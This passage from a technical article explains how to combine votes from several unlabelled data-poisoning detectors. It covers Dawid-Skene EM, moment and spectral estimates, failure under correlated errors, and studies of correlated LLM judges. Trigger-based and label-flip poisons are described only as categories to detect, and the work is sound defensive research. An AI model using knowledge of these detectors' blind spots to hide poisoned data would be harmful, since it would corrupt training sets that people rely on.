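| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

A model is identifiable if only one set of parameters, up to swapping the class names, fits the distribution of votes. With only two detectors, the model is not identifiable. Hanada and Futami give an example in which half of all items are positive and each detector flags half of all items. Both detectors flag 31% of items, and neither flags another 31%. The first detector's TPR could be anywhere between 0.62 and 1, and the better the first detector is, the worse the second must be.

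The ambiguity can also affect the poison rate. Without C, the votes of A and B fit both of these descriptions:

| | Prevalence | TPR of A | FPR of A | TPR of B | FPR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 2% | 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.70 | 0.100 |
| Alternative | 5% | 0.447 | 0.047 | 0.612 | 0.086 |

Both predict 175 samples flagged by A and B, 495 by A alone, 945 by B alone and 8,385 by neither. The alternative has more than twice as much poison and makes B the more sensitive detector. No number of additional votes from A and B would settle which is right.

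### Solving for three detectors

A third detector adds two covariances:

- A and B: 0.0196 × 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.009996
- A and C: 0.0196 × 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.006664
- B and C: 0.0196 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.004704

The defender sees only the numbers on the right. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third cancels the gaps of B and C:

√(0.009996 × 0.006664 / 0.004704) = 0.119.

This is √(π(1 − π)) times A's gap, or 0.14 × 0.85. The same calculation gives 0.084 for B and 0.056 for C. The defender knows the ratios between the gaps but needs the prevalence to find their sizes.

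The prevalence comes from the third moment. For each sample, subtract each detector's flag rate from its vote, multiply the three results together, and average over all samples. In the model this average is

T = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) d_A d_B d_C.

The factor 1 − 2π measures how lopsided the classes are, and is zero when they are equally common. In the example T is 0.003838. Dividing it by 0.119 × 0.084 × 0.056 again cancels the gaps and gives

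t = (1 − 2π) / √(π(1 − π)) = 6.857.

Solving for the prevalence, as Hanada and Futami do, gives π = ½ × (1 − t / √(t² + 4)) = 0.02. A's gap is then 0.119 / 0.14 = 0.85. Its FPR is its flag rate minus the prevalence times the gap, 0.067 − 0.02 × 0.85 = 0.05. Its TPR is the FPR plus the gap, 0.05 + 0.85 = 0.90. On the same vote frequencies, EM started from majority vote still ranked A last after five rounds.

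All three detectors must be informative, meaning that none has a gap of zero. If C were useless, its covariances with A and B would be zero, so the calculation would divide by zero and the defender would effectively have only two detectors. This is a real risk in poisoning, because detectors that work well on one attack often fail on another. Having more than three detectors is safer, because as long as three are informative, the method also recovers the error rates of the useless ones.

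### The mirror image

A square root can be positive or negative, so the calculation also returns the mirror-image solution, with the class names swapped and every gap negative. If the covariances among A, B and C are all positive, their gaps have the same sign. If a fourth detector has negative covariances with all three, its gap has the opposite sign, but the votes can't show whether it or the other three are right.

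The usual tie-breaker is to assume that most detectors beat chance, meaning that their TPR exceeds their FPR. This is a weak requirement, since a detector with a TPR of 0.06 and an FPR of 0.05 meets it. If this assumption selects a solution in which more than half of the data is poisoned, then probably either most of the detectors flag clean samples more often than poisoned ones or the model doesn't fit.

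### Testing the fit with four detectors

With three detectors, there is almost no way to discover that the model's assumptions are false. The model has as many unknowns as there are independent vote-pattern frequencies, so it usually reproduces those frequencies exactly either way. The only warning would be an impossible estimate, such as a TPR above 1.

With a fourth detector, D, the defender can calculate A's 0.119 in three ways, using B and C, B and D, or C and D. If the answers differ by more than sampling error, the model is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model is right, because the answers can still agree when detectors share some kinds of errors.

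### How many samples it takes

The calculations so far used exact frequencies, but the defender must estimate them from a limited number of samples. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) gives a formula for the sampling error of a covariance. With 10,000 samples, the estimated covariance of B and C has a standard error of 0.0014, which is 29% of the true value of 0.0047. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

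Rare poison makes this much harder. If an attacker plants 250 poisons regardless of the size of the dataset, the covariance of B and C is about twice its standard error among 50,000 samples. Among ten million, it is only about a sixth of its standard error, so the defender could not tell it from zero. Adding clean samples shrinks the covariance in proportion to the prevalence, but the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of samples. Running EM instead does not solve this problem, because with three detectors, maximum likelihood gives the same answer as the moment calculation whenever that answer is valid.

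Stricter thresholds can help. If B and C kept the same gaps but had FPRs of 0.001, their covariance in the dataset of ten million would be about seven times its standard error. But a stricter threshold also lowers the TPR, so the defender would gain only if the FPR fell much faster than the TPR.

### Two detectors and two populations

A defender with only two detectors can identify their error rates by applying them to two groups of samples. Hui and Walter (1980) showed this for medical tests in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. In Hanada and Futami's restatement of the conditions, the prevalence must differ between the groups, each detector must have the same TPR and FPR in both, and the detectors must be conditionally independent. Both detectors must also beat chance, and each group must contain positive and negative samples. Each group then supplies three frequencies, for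 a total of six, which equals the number of unknowns (four rates and two prevalences).

Suppose A and B vote on licensed data with 1% poison and scraped data with 5%:

| | Licensed | Scraped |
|---|---|---|
| A's flag rate | 0.0585 | 0.0925 |
| B's flag rate | 0.1060 | 0.1300 |
| Covariance | 0.005049 | 0.024225 |

From licensed to scraped data, A's flag rate rises by 0.034 and B's by 0.024. Only the prevalence has changed, so the ratio of the two rises, 0.706, is the ratio of B's gap to A's. Write q for A's flag rate in a group. The model then implies that

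covariance / 0.706 + q² = (TPR_A + FPR_A) × q − TPR_A × FPR_A.

The right-hand side is a straight line in q, and each group gives one point on it. Here the slope is 0.95 and the intercept is −0.045. The two numbers that add up to 0.95 and multiply to 0.045 are 0.90 and 0.05, which are A's TPR and FPR.

The requirement that each detector have the same error rates in both groups is hard to meet, because scraped data are messier and probably cause more false alarms. Suppose A's FPR is 0.05 on the licensed data but 0.06 on the scraped data. The calculation then gives B a TPR of 0.57 instead of 0.70 and puts the poison rate of the scraped data at 6.4% instead of 5%. These wrong estimates still fit all six frequencies perfectly, so the defender would see nothing wrong. The estimates also become unstable if the two groups have nearly the same prevalence. Hanada and Futami split items into groups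 by a classifier's score, which makes a difference in prevalence likely but doesn't guarantee it.

### Spectral methods

With many detectors, a defender can use all the covariances together instead of three at a time. Parisi and colleagues arrange them in a table with one row and one column per detector. Each entry off the diagonal is π(1 − π) times the product of the two detectors' gaps. These entries therefore fit a rank-one table, in which every entry is the product of two numbers from a single list. Parisi and colleagues use them to estimate the diagonal values that would complete such a table, then calculate its leading eigenvector, whose entries are proportional to the detectors' gaps.

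The eigenvector's entries rank the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR. Parisi and colleagues assume that the items are independent draws from one population, that the detectors are conditionally independent, and that most of them beat chance. Under these assumptions, the error in the eigenvector shrinks with the square root of the number of items. The error grows as the eigenvalue gets smaller, and the eigenvalue is about 13 times smaller at a prevalence of 2% than at 50%.

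Balanced accuracy can be the wrong measure when poison is rare. The specialised detector with a TPR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.001 has a gap of 0.299, so it would rank below C. Yet at a prevalence of 2%, 86% of its flags would be correct, compared with 6% of C's.

Parisi and colleagues also use the eigenvector to weight the votes in a rule they call the Spectral Meta-Learner. Each detector's vote counts as plus or minus its entry, and the sign of the total decides the label. This approximates the maximum-likelihood rule when all detectors are close to chance. With A, B and C, it gives the same answers as majority vote. If only B and C flag a sample, the total is −0.85 + 0.60 + 0.40 = 0.15, so the rule flags it, although the model's posterior is only 4%. The rule does not use the prevalence, and gives a flag and its absence the same weight.

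Parisi and colleagues mainly recommend these labels as a starting point for EM and report that they work better than majority vote in simulations and on real data. When poison is rare, starting EM from estimated rates would be safer, because in this example the labels are no better than majority vote's.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, start from estimated rates, and their method handles any number of classes. It has two stages:

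1. Divide the detectors into three groups and average the votes within each group. Use the second and third moments of the averages to estimate each group's confusion matrix, then estimate each detector's own matrix by comparing its votes with those of another group.
2. Run EM from these estimates.

The first stage extends the calculation for A, B and C by using groups of detectors instead of single detectors. It only has to produce rough estimates, because EM then improves them. This is useful because spectral estimates alone can be less accurate than EM run from several random starting points.

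In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) find a related pattern in plain agreement rates. With K classes, the table of agreement rates between honest annotators has rank K² once the diagonal is removed. Using this pattern requires more than K² honest annotators, so at least five for two classes and 17 for the anaesthetists' four grades.

### The best achievable error rate

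Even with perfectly known error rates, the votes can be too weak to separate poisoned from clean samples. Flagging every sample with a posterior above one half makes the fewest mistakes on average, and the share of samples it gets wrong is at most

√(π(1 − π)) × ∏ⱼ ρⱼ, where ρⱼ = √(TPRⱼ × FPRⱼ) + √((1 − TPRⱼ)(1 − FPRⱼ)).

A useless detector has ρ = 1 and leaves the bound unchanged. Detector B has ρ = 0.784, so each additional independent detector like B lowers the bound by about 22%. If 2% of the samples are poisoned, 43 such detectors would be enough to label all 10,000 samples correctly with at least 95% probability.

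The defender also has to estimate the rates. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result that, in the simple model with a single accuracy per detector, the parameters with the highest likelihood give the best possible rate of convergence. But EM may stop at a local maximum with lower likelihood, so the labels a program produces may not converge at that rate. For their own two-stage method, they prove that a single round of EM is enough to come within a logarithmic factor of the best rate any method could guarantee.

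Their theorem requires every class to occur and every detector to vote on some items. In each group, the average confusion matrix must be invertible, which for two classes means that the group's average gap is not zero. The average probability of a correct answer must also exceed that of any particular wrong answer. With two classes, this requires an average TPR above one half, which detectors tuned for few false alarms may not reach. Because the conditions on each group apply to averages, a group can contain bad detectors as long as the others make up for them.

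Their version of EM also treats all classes as equally common. This hardly matters with many detectors, because the votes outweigh the assumed prevalence. But with only three, assuming equal classes raises the posterior of a sample flagged only by B and C from 4% to 69%. A defender can keep the spectral start but should use the full EM, which estimates the prevalence.

Hanada and Futami prove that with a fixed number of detectors, the error in the maximum-likelihood estimates shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of items. They assume that the model is correct and that the prevalence and all the rates stay away from 0 and 1. Their result applies to the highest peak of the likelihood, which a fitting program may not reach.

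These theorems all assume conditional independence and the same error rates for every item of a class, but they can't show that real detectors meet these assumptions. Two kinds of poison in one dataset can violate both assumptions if each detector recognises only one kind. The theorems also don't guarantee that the positive class corresponds to poisoning. If several detectors react to unusual formatting, the split that best explains their votes could be between tidy and messy samples. Somebody has to look at some of the samples to find out what the positive class contains.

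### Adding trusted examples

Trusted examples are easy to include in EM. The E-step keeps the posterior probability of poisoning at 1 for verified poisons and 0 for verified clean samples, and the M-step counts these samples like any others.

Very few verified samples are enough to rule out the mirror image. The probability that A flags none of five verified clean samples is 77% under the true solution, where A's FPR is 0.05, but 1 in 100,000 under the mirror image, where it is 0.90.

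Verified clean samples can even make two detectors sufficient in principle. Once the defender knows both FPRs, only the prevalence and the two TPRs remain, and two detectors supply three frequencies. In the example, A's flag rate is 0.017 above its FPR and B's is 0.012 above. The model then gives

(1 − π) / π = 0.009996 / (0.017 × 0.012) = 49,

and so π = 0.02.

But the FPRs have to be known very precisely. With 300 verified clean samples, the standard error of B's FPR is 0.017, which is more than the excess of 0.012. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the excess would take about 62,500 verified clean samples.

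Verified poisons are more useful, and the votes can help find them. The three detectors unanimously flag about 85 of the 10,000 samples, and about 76 of those are poisoned. A random set of 85 samples would contain about two poisons. The defender can't calculate TPRs from the 76 poisons alone, because every detector flagged all of them. EM remains valid as long as the defender chose which samples to verify only by their votes and EM also uses the votes on the unverified samples.

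Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, had only two voters and used trusted examples. Two language models sorted 35,278 code comments that mentioned AI tools, first by programming task and then by the AI's contribution. The models disagreed on 33% of the comments about the task and on 43% about the contribution. The task question had seven possible answers, including "false positive" for comments that didn't describe real AI use. Two voters and seven answers give 90 unknowns but only 48 independent frequencies, so the votes alone could not determine the error rates.

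Al Mujahid and colleagues supplied the missing information by setting the initial prevalences and confusion matrices from 400 human-labelled comments and adding pseudo-counts that favoured correct answers. They tested the combined labels on another 100 labelled comments. Chance-corrected agreement with the human labels was 0.70 for the task and 0.81 for the contribution. The same measure of agreement between the two human annotators, before they discussed their differences, was 0.76 and 0.66. The combined labels were about as close to the human labels as the annotators were to each other. The researchers did not score either language model separately, so combining them may have been no better than using the stronger one.

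The trusted examples also contained no false positives, because the annotators had removed them from the labelled set, yet the model placed 7,697 comments in that category. Neither the 400 trusted examples nor the 100 test comments could show whether those assignments were correct. A defender who has verified clean samples but no verified poisons has a similar problem.

Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more voters and a stronger anchor when they relabelled 15,446 video clips. Annotators marked whether each possible label was visible or audible in the clip. The model kept the labels of trusted clips fixed and started each annotator's confusion matrix from that person's errors on those clips. In-house experts had no such record, so the model gave them 50 pseudo-counts in favour of correct answers.

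Even so, the model deleted too many common labels, such as male speech and wind noise. Zverev and colleagues had another AI model review the cases where Dawid-Skene and majority vote disagreed, and accepted all of its proposals after checking them. They don't explain the deletions. One possible cause is that Dawid-Skene used a single prevalence for all labels, which would be too low for the common ones. A defender who pools data from several sources could have the same problem, because with a single prevalence the model would flag too few samples from the most heavily poisoned source.

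## Theory: what happens when detectors err together

### Independence given the true label

The Dawid-Skene model assumes conditional independence. For each true label y and every pattern of votes,

P(V₁ = v₁, ..., Vₘ = vₘ | Y = y) = ∏ⱼ P(Vⱼ = vⱼ | Y = y).

Plain independence is the same equation without the label:

P(V₁ = v₁, ..., Vₘ = vₘ) = ∏ⱼ P(Vⱼ = vⱼ).

Informative detectors are never independent across all samples, because they all respond to the same poison. In the running example, where 2% of samples are poisoned, B flags 26% of the samples that A flags but only 10% of those that A passes. Conditional independence requires only that this dependence disappear within each class, so B must flag 70% of poisoned samples and 10% of clean samples whether or not A flags them.

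If the detectors share errors, the covariance formula gains two terms:

Cov(Vⱼ, Vₖ) = π(1 − π)dⱼdₖ + π Cov(Vⱼ, Vₖ | Y = 1) + (1 − π) Cov(Vⱼ, Vₖ | Y = 0).

The term containing the gaps dⱼ and dₖ comes from the poison, while the other two come from dependence within the poisoned and the clean class. The defender can calculate only the sum of the three. When poison is rare, shared false alarms easily outweigh the poison term. If B and C erred independently, 2% of clean samples would trigger both. If 2.5% did instead, the covariance between B and C would roughly double, and the model would attribute the whole increase to poison.

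### Why poisoning detectors share errors

*Ranking and Combining Latent Structured Predictive Scores without Labeled Data* (2024) gives overlapping training data and similar algorithms as reasons why predictors depend on each other. Both probably apply to poisoning detectors. Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and Activation Clustering all work on a neural network's internal representations, which a defender would probably take from a single trained network. If that network represents an unusual clean sample far from the rest of its class, all three may flag it. Likewise, two judges that use the same language model with different instructions can make the same mistakes.

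Detectors with nothing in common can still share errors if some samples are hard for all of them. A badly scanned document might have strange representations, a high training loss and neighbours with other labels, even if nobody has tampered with it. Similarly, every detector might miss a subtle poison.

Several kinds of poison in one dataset have the opposite effect. If each detector specialises in one kind, a second detector is less likely to catch a poison that the first one catches. Votes on the poisoned samples then have negative covariance, which can make the detectors appear less skilled than they are.

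### Copies of one detector

Suppose the defender adds a detector that always votes the same as B, perhaps because two software packages implement the same method under different names. When B flags a sample, the model multiplies the odds of poison by 7 for B and by another 7 for the copy. When B passes a sample, each copy divides the odds by 3. With all error rates fixed at their true values, the posteriors are:

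| Votes of A, B, C | B alone | With one copy of B | With two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.043 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The copies add no evidence, so the correct probabilities are still those in the "B alone" column. In the dataset of 10,000 samples, two copies are enough to push 186 clean samples and 8 poisoned ones above a cut-off of one half, even though A, the best detector, cleared all of them.

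Near-copies are harder to handle because they add some information. Suppose a detector has the same error rates as B and its votes have a correlation of 0.5 with B's within each class. Flags from both should multiply the odds by 10.8. The model multiplies them by 49, while a defender who drops the near-copy multiplies them by 7, which is closer to the correct value.

Copies do even more damage when EM has to estimate the error rates. If the defender runs A, C, B and two copies of B, three of the five votes are always identical, so majority vote simply repeats B's vote. Starting EM from majority vote gives these estimates:

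| | Prevalence | TPR of A | FPR of A | TPR of B | FPR of B | TPR of C | FPR of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 11.2% | 0.16 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| True values | 2.0% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The next E-step gives every sample that B flags a posterior of 1 and every other sample a posterior of 0, so the estimates never change again. Only one in eight samples in this "poisoned" class is actually poisoned. Trying several starting points, the usual precaution, wouldn't recover the true rates. This solution has a much higher likelihood than the true rates because it accounts for the fact that B and its copies never disagree.

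### Two kinds of poison

Now suppose half of the poisons contain a trigger and the other half have flipped labels. One detector looks for triggers and another for wrong labels. Each flags 90% of its own type, 5% of the other type and 5% of the clean samples, so each has an overall TPR of 0.475 and a gap of 0.425.

Under conditional independence, the two detectors' votes would have a covariance of about 0.0035. But only 4.5% of the poisons are flagged by both detectors, compared with the 22.6% that conditional independence predicts. This lowers the covariance by 0.0036, leaving about −0.00007. In 10,000 samples with 2% poison, about 33 samples would be flagged by both, compared with about 34 if the detectors had the same flag rates but voted independently of each other. Their votes therefore look like those of useless detectors, even though between them they flag 90.5% of the poisons.

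Even with the correct overall TPRs and FPRs, the model would assign a 65% posterior probability of being poisoned to a sample that both detectors flag, when the true probability is 27%. Once one detector has flagged a sample, a flag from the other adds much less evidence than the model assumes.

Adding a second detector of each type does not solve the problem. The two trigger detectors now have a clear positive covariance, as do the two label detectors, but the covariance between types is still almost zero. A split between samples with triggers and all other samples fits these votes better than a split between poisoned and clean samples, so EM could settle on it. EM would then give a sample that both label detectors flag and both trigger detectors pass a posterior probability of being poisoned below 1 in 10,000, when the true probability is 77%.

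### Messy samples in the positive class

As noted earlier, EM may separate messy samples from tidy ones instead of poisoned samples from clean ones. Suppose that a tenth of the clean samples are messy and that all three detectors in the running example flag messy samples more often than tidy ones:

| | Share of dataset | A flags | B flags | C flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 2.0% | 90% | 70% | 60% |
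| Clean but messy | 9.8% | 32% | 55% | 65% |
| Clean and tidy | 88.2% | 2% | 5% | 15% |

Every detector has the same overall TPR and FPR as before, and within each row the detectors err independently. The three-detector calculation now gives a prevalence of 11.5%, TPRs of 0.43, 0.60 and 0.63 for A, B and C, and FPRs of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.15. The positive class is now a mixture of poisoned and messy samples, most of them messy.

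The wrong estimates fit the vote frequencies exactly, as often happens with only three detectors, so the defender couldn't detect the error from the votes, and EM would stay at this solution. All three detectors flag 189 of 10,000 samples. The model gives each of these samples a 99% probability of being poisoned, but only 40% of them are. If the defender deleted every sample with a posterior above one half, they would remove 768 samples, 167 of them poisoned.

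### Correlated language-model judges

Researchers can measure shared errors directly in language-model judges by comparing their votes with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences from MNLI, a standard language dataset. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators.

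The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.39. A formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = m / [1 + (m − 1) × average correlation] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, majority vote was right on about 94%.

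Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than majority vote, at 70.7%. On the study's other three datasets, the two methods never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points. Weighting the judges by accuracies measured on known answers gave only 72.2% on MNLI, so better estimates of each judge's accuracy would not have closed the gap.

Kohli tested whether the gap arose because the judges found the same items hard. The test divided the items into three levels of difficulty, based on disagreement among the human annotators, and repeated the simulation. Difficulty explained just 6.8% of the gap with three levels and 13.5% with ten. Human disagreement may be a poor measure of what is hard for a language model, though, and the majority of annotators may be wrong on ambiguous items. Even on the items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, however, the effective number was only 2.67.

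Knowing who made the judges did little to predict which ones shared errors. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason before answering increased the average correlation to 0.46.

More accurate models may share even more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from the RewardBench dataset, the models averaged 92% accuracy, with an error correlation of 0.56. All these judges were answering ordinary evaluation questions, so the figures may not carry over to poisoned data. But they show that a defender can't count on models from different suppliers to vote independently.

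### Checking for dependence

A defender with at least four detectors can compare the covariances between the detectors' votes with those the fitted model predicts. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) recommends looking for correlations the fitted model doesn't explain before fitting a more complicated one. It also suggests testing whether a model with dependence better predicts the votes on held-out items.

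The earlier check with four detectors avoids fitting the model. It amounts to testing whether these three products of covariances are equal:

Cov(A, B) × Cov(C, D) = Cov(A, C) × Cov(B, D) = Cov(A, D) × Cov(B, C).

If D is a copy of B, the two products in which B and D appear in separate covariances are both 0.000047, but the product containing Cov(B, D) is 0.000663, about 14 times as large. This mismatch indicates a problem with either the pair B and D or the pair A and C. Here the defender can tell which pair it is because B and D vote identically, but if D were only a near-copy, the defender would need more detectors to tell.

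Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, turned this idea into a score for every pair of detectors:

sᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ |rᵢⱼrₖₗ − rᵢₗrₖⱼ|,

where r is a covariance and the sum runs over pairs of other detectors. A high score suggests that detectors i and j share errors. The researchers tried it on 124 programs that look for cancer mutations in DNA, in a dataset with known answers. High scores reliably picked out the pairs with strong dependence, even though the score used only the programs' votes. A defender with five or ten detectors would have far fewer comparisons to average.

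These checks can miss weak or indirect dependence. Suppose the defender in the messy-data example adds a detector D that flags 50% of poisoned samples, 30% of messy clean samples and 5% of tidy ones. The defender can then calculate A's value of √(π(1 − π)) × d in three ways, with results of 0.131, 0.141 and 0.138. With 10,000 samples, these differences are too small to distinguish from sampling error.

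Trusted examples provide a more direct test of independence. If B and C err independently, they should flag about six of the same samples among 300 verified clean ones. In the messy-data example, they would flag about 13 of the same samples, nearly three standard errors too many. This test can't detect whether the detectors' errors are dependent on poisoned samples. Testing that would require verified poisons of every relevant type.

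A low average correlation is also weak evidence of safety. Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answers to some questions, choosing ones where judges biased by response order already favored the answer that the reversal made wrong. As the share of reversed answers rose to 20%, the correlation among the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the judges look more independent. But the majority decision was correct for only 79% of the items selected as most reliable based on the judges' votes. The experiment was artificial, but it shows why a defender should examine particular groups of detectors as well as the overall average.

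### Dropping and grouping detectors

The simplest remedy is to keep one detector from each group of near-duplicates. This works perfectly for exact copies, but with near-copies it discards some evidence, and the defender must choose which detector to keep without knowing the detectors' error rates.

Jaffe and colleagues tested this approach on three of the DNA datasets by comparing two votes of only five programs each, one using the programs with the highest estimated accuracy and the other using programs from different groups. Choosing from different groups lowered the balanced error, which averages the error rates of the two classes, from 2.3% to 2.0%, 4.1% to 2.8%, and 2.9% to 2.5%.

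The groups should be based on the detectors' votes rather than their names or makers. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of judges fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other judges, improved the majority vote by 1.3 percentage points. A poor detector can still make the result worse even if it is independent of the others. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier judges and small open models had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but majority-vote accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while the three most accurate frontier judges alone reached 93.3%.

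The defender can combine each group's votes into a single vote instead of dropping detectors. Traganitis and Giannakis do this with annotators they suspect of working together. Their method uses the pattern of agreement rates to split the annotators into two groups, then merges the suspects' answers into one label per item and treats those labels as coming from one annotator. The suspects' answers may depend on each other in any way, but they must be independent of the honest annotators' answers given the true labels.

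### Adding a hidden layer

The hierarchical model of Jaffe and colleagues adds a layer between the true label and the votes. Each group of detectors has its own hidden yes-or-no variable, α, which is influenced by the true label and in turn influences the group's votes. Detectors in different groups are independent given the true label, but detectors in the same group are independent only when α is also given. If B and its copies form one group, α is B's vote, and the model counts that vote once.

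Fitting the model takes four steps:

1. Calculate the dependence score for every pair of detectors.
2. Use the scores to sort the detectors into groups, trying different numbers of groups and keeping the division that best fits the covariances.
3. Within each group, treat α as the unknown label and estimate it with an ordinary method for conditionally independent detectors.
4. Treat the estimated α of each group as one detector's vote and apply the same kind of method again to estimate the true labels.

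Finding the best grouping is computationally intractable in general, so step 2 approximates it. Calculating the scores takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of detectors, but still less than an hour for a few hundred. Having too few detectors is a bigger problem, because steps 3 and 4 each need at least three informative voters. A group of two detectors is therefore too small for step 3.

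On the three DNA datasets, the balanced errors of the full set of programs were:

| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single program | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Majority vote | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| EM with a spectral start | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Independence rule with true error rates | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Hierarchical model | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

EM did as well as a rule that used every program's true error rates but assumed independence. The remaining errors therefore came from that assumption or from the limited information in the votes, not from poor estimates of the error rates. The hierarchical model did better than EM every time. In Dataset 2, the best single program did better than any combination, but in practice nobody would have known which program that was.

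In simulations with 20 detectors and one dependent group, the hierarchical model nearly matched the best possible rule when the group had six or fewer members. With larger groups, it had more trouble finding the correct grouping, and its accuracy fell.

*Ranking and Combining Latent Structured Predictive Scores without Labeled Data* later extended the idea to continuous scores. It treats each detector's score as a noisy version of its group's hidden score, instead of reducing it to a vote. *A Deep Learning Approach to Unsupervised Ensemble Learning* (2016) shows that the Dawid-Skene model is equivalent to a restricted Boltzmann machine (a simple kind of neural network) with one hidden unit, and proposes deeper networks for dependent detectors.

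### Adding classes and context

A hidden layer of this kind still assumes one positive class, so it does not address several kinds of poison. The defender could fit three latent classes: clean samples, poisons with triggers and poisons with flipped labels. In the example with two detectors for each type, this completely removes the dependence between detectors, and the sample that both label detectors flagged is assigned the correct probability of 77%. Three classes could also separate poisoned, messy and tidy samples.

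More classes require more detectors. With m detectors, a three-class model has 3m + 2 unknowns, so three detectors give too few frequencies to estimate them. Four detectors give 15 frequencies for 14 unknowns, but having enough frequencies doesn't guarantee that the model is identifiable. Each type of poison is also rarer than poison as a whole, which makes its error rates harder to estimate. The defender must also choose the number of classes and work out which ones contain poison.

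If the defender can observe what makes a sample difficult, the model can include that information. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2024) assumes that language-model judges err independently given both the true label and the text they are judging. A small neural network estimates the probability of each label from the text, and one version also lets each judge's error rates vary with the text. In the messy-data example, knowing which samples are messy would be enough to restore conditional independence.

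This version reached 81.1% accuracy with small judges on a test of false statements in dialogue, compared with 76.8% for Dawid-Skene. Some of the gain came from the network's ability to recognise correct answers, since training it on majority votes alone gave 78.8%. Sun and colleagues still found that their judges' errors were correlated, and left the problem to future research.

### Learning links between detectors

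A more general approach adds links between individual detectors. Snorkel, which labels training data by combining user-written rules, can include a term for each pair of rules that tend to vote together. It can learn from the votes which pairs to link, using a penalty that removes weak links.

Balasubramanian and colleagues use an Ising model, originally a model of magnets, in which

P(V₁, ..., Vₘ | Y = y) ∝ exp(Σⱼ hⱼVⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₖ WⱼₖVⱼVₖ).

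The number hⱼ controls how readily detector j flags a sample, and Wⱼₖ is positive if detectors j and k tend to flag the same samples. The values of h differ between the two classes. If W is the same for both, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that account for the dependence. If W also differs, the rule needs extra terms for pairs of votes, as it does for the two specialised detectors. A flag from one multiplies the odds of poison by 86 compared with no flags, but a flag from the other then only doubles them.

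Adding judges doesn't always make up for ignoring these links. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this with an example in which every judge is better than chance but the judges sometimes make the same mistake on positive items. A rule that assumes independence counts their agreement as overwhelming evidence for the wrong label, and it gets a fixed share of items wrong however many judges there are. The best rule's error rate approaches zero as judges are added, because such strong agreement occurs only on positive items here. Poisoning is less favourable, because a poison that every detector misses gets the same votes as most clean samples, and no rule could tell them apart.

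In experiments with six language-model judges, they fitted all the models except simple majority vote to unlabelled votes with EM. The test accuracies were:

| Task | Links that differ by class | Same links for both classes | Weighted vote assuming independence | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 90% | 88% | 82% | 80% |
| Toxic comments | 79% | 77% | 72% | 69% |
| Accuracy of a summary | 68% | 64% | 61% | 60% |

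These are substantial gains, but at least the toxicity and summary datasets had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative items. With 2% poison, the defender would have to estimate the links among poisons from very few samples. Hossain and colleagues tried a simpler correction. They ranked items by how strongly the judges agreed, discounting agreement between judges with correlated errors, and kept the highest-ranked items. On eight factuality datasets, this did no better than plain majority vote.

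The full version also has many more parameters. With links that differ by class, five detectors give 31 unknowns, as many as the independent vote-pattern frequencies, and six give 43 unknowns for 63 frequencies. Flexible links can also account for agreement that actually comes from detecting poison. Two detectors might flag the same samples because both recognise poison or because both make the same mistake, and a model that allows for both explanations needs patterns among larger sets of detectors, or trusted examples, to distinguish them.

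## Comparisons on data with known answers

Researchers measure the Dawid-Skene model's accuracy on items whose true labels they know. They give the model only the votes, then compare its answers with the true labels.

### Crowdsourced labels

The largest body of evidence comes from crowdsourcing, where several people label each item for a small payment. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) lists results for 33 datasets, a few of them near-duplicates. In RTE, one of the oldest (2008), ten people per item judged whether one sentence followed from another.

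A common score is macro F1. The F1 of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, and macro F1 averages this over the classes. On this score, Dawid-Skene beat majority vote on 25 of the 33 datasets, tied on three and lost on five. Most differences were small, and the median gain was 0.02. On RTE, for example, Dawid-Skene scored 0.927 and majority vote 0.919.

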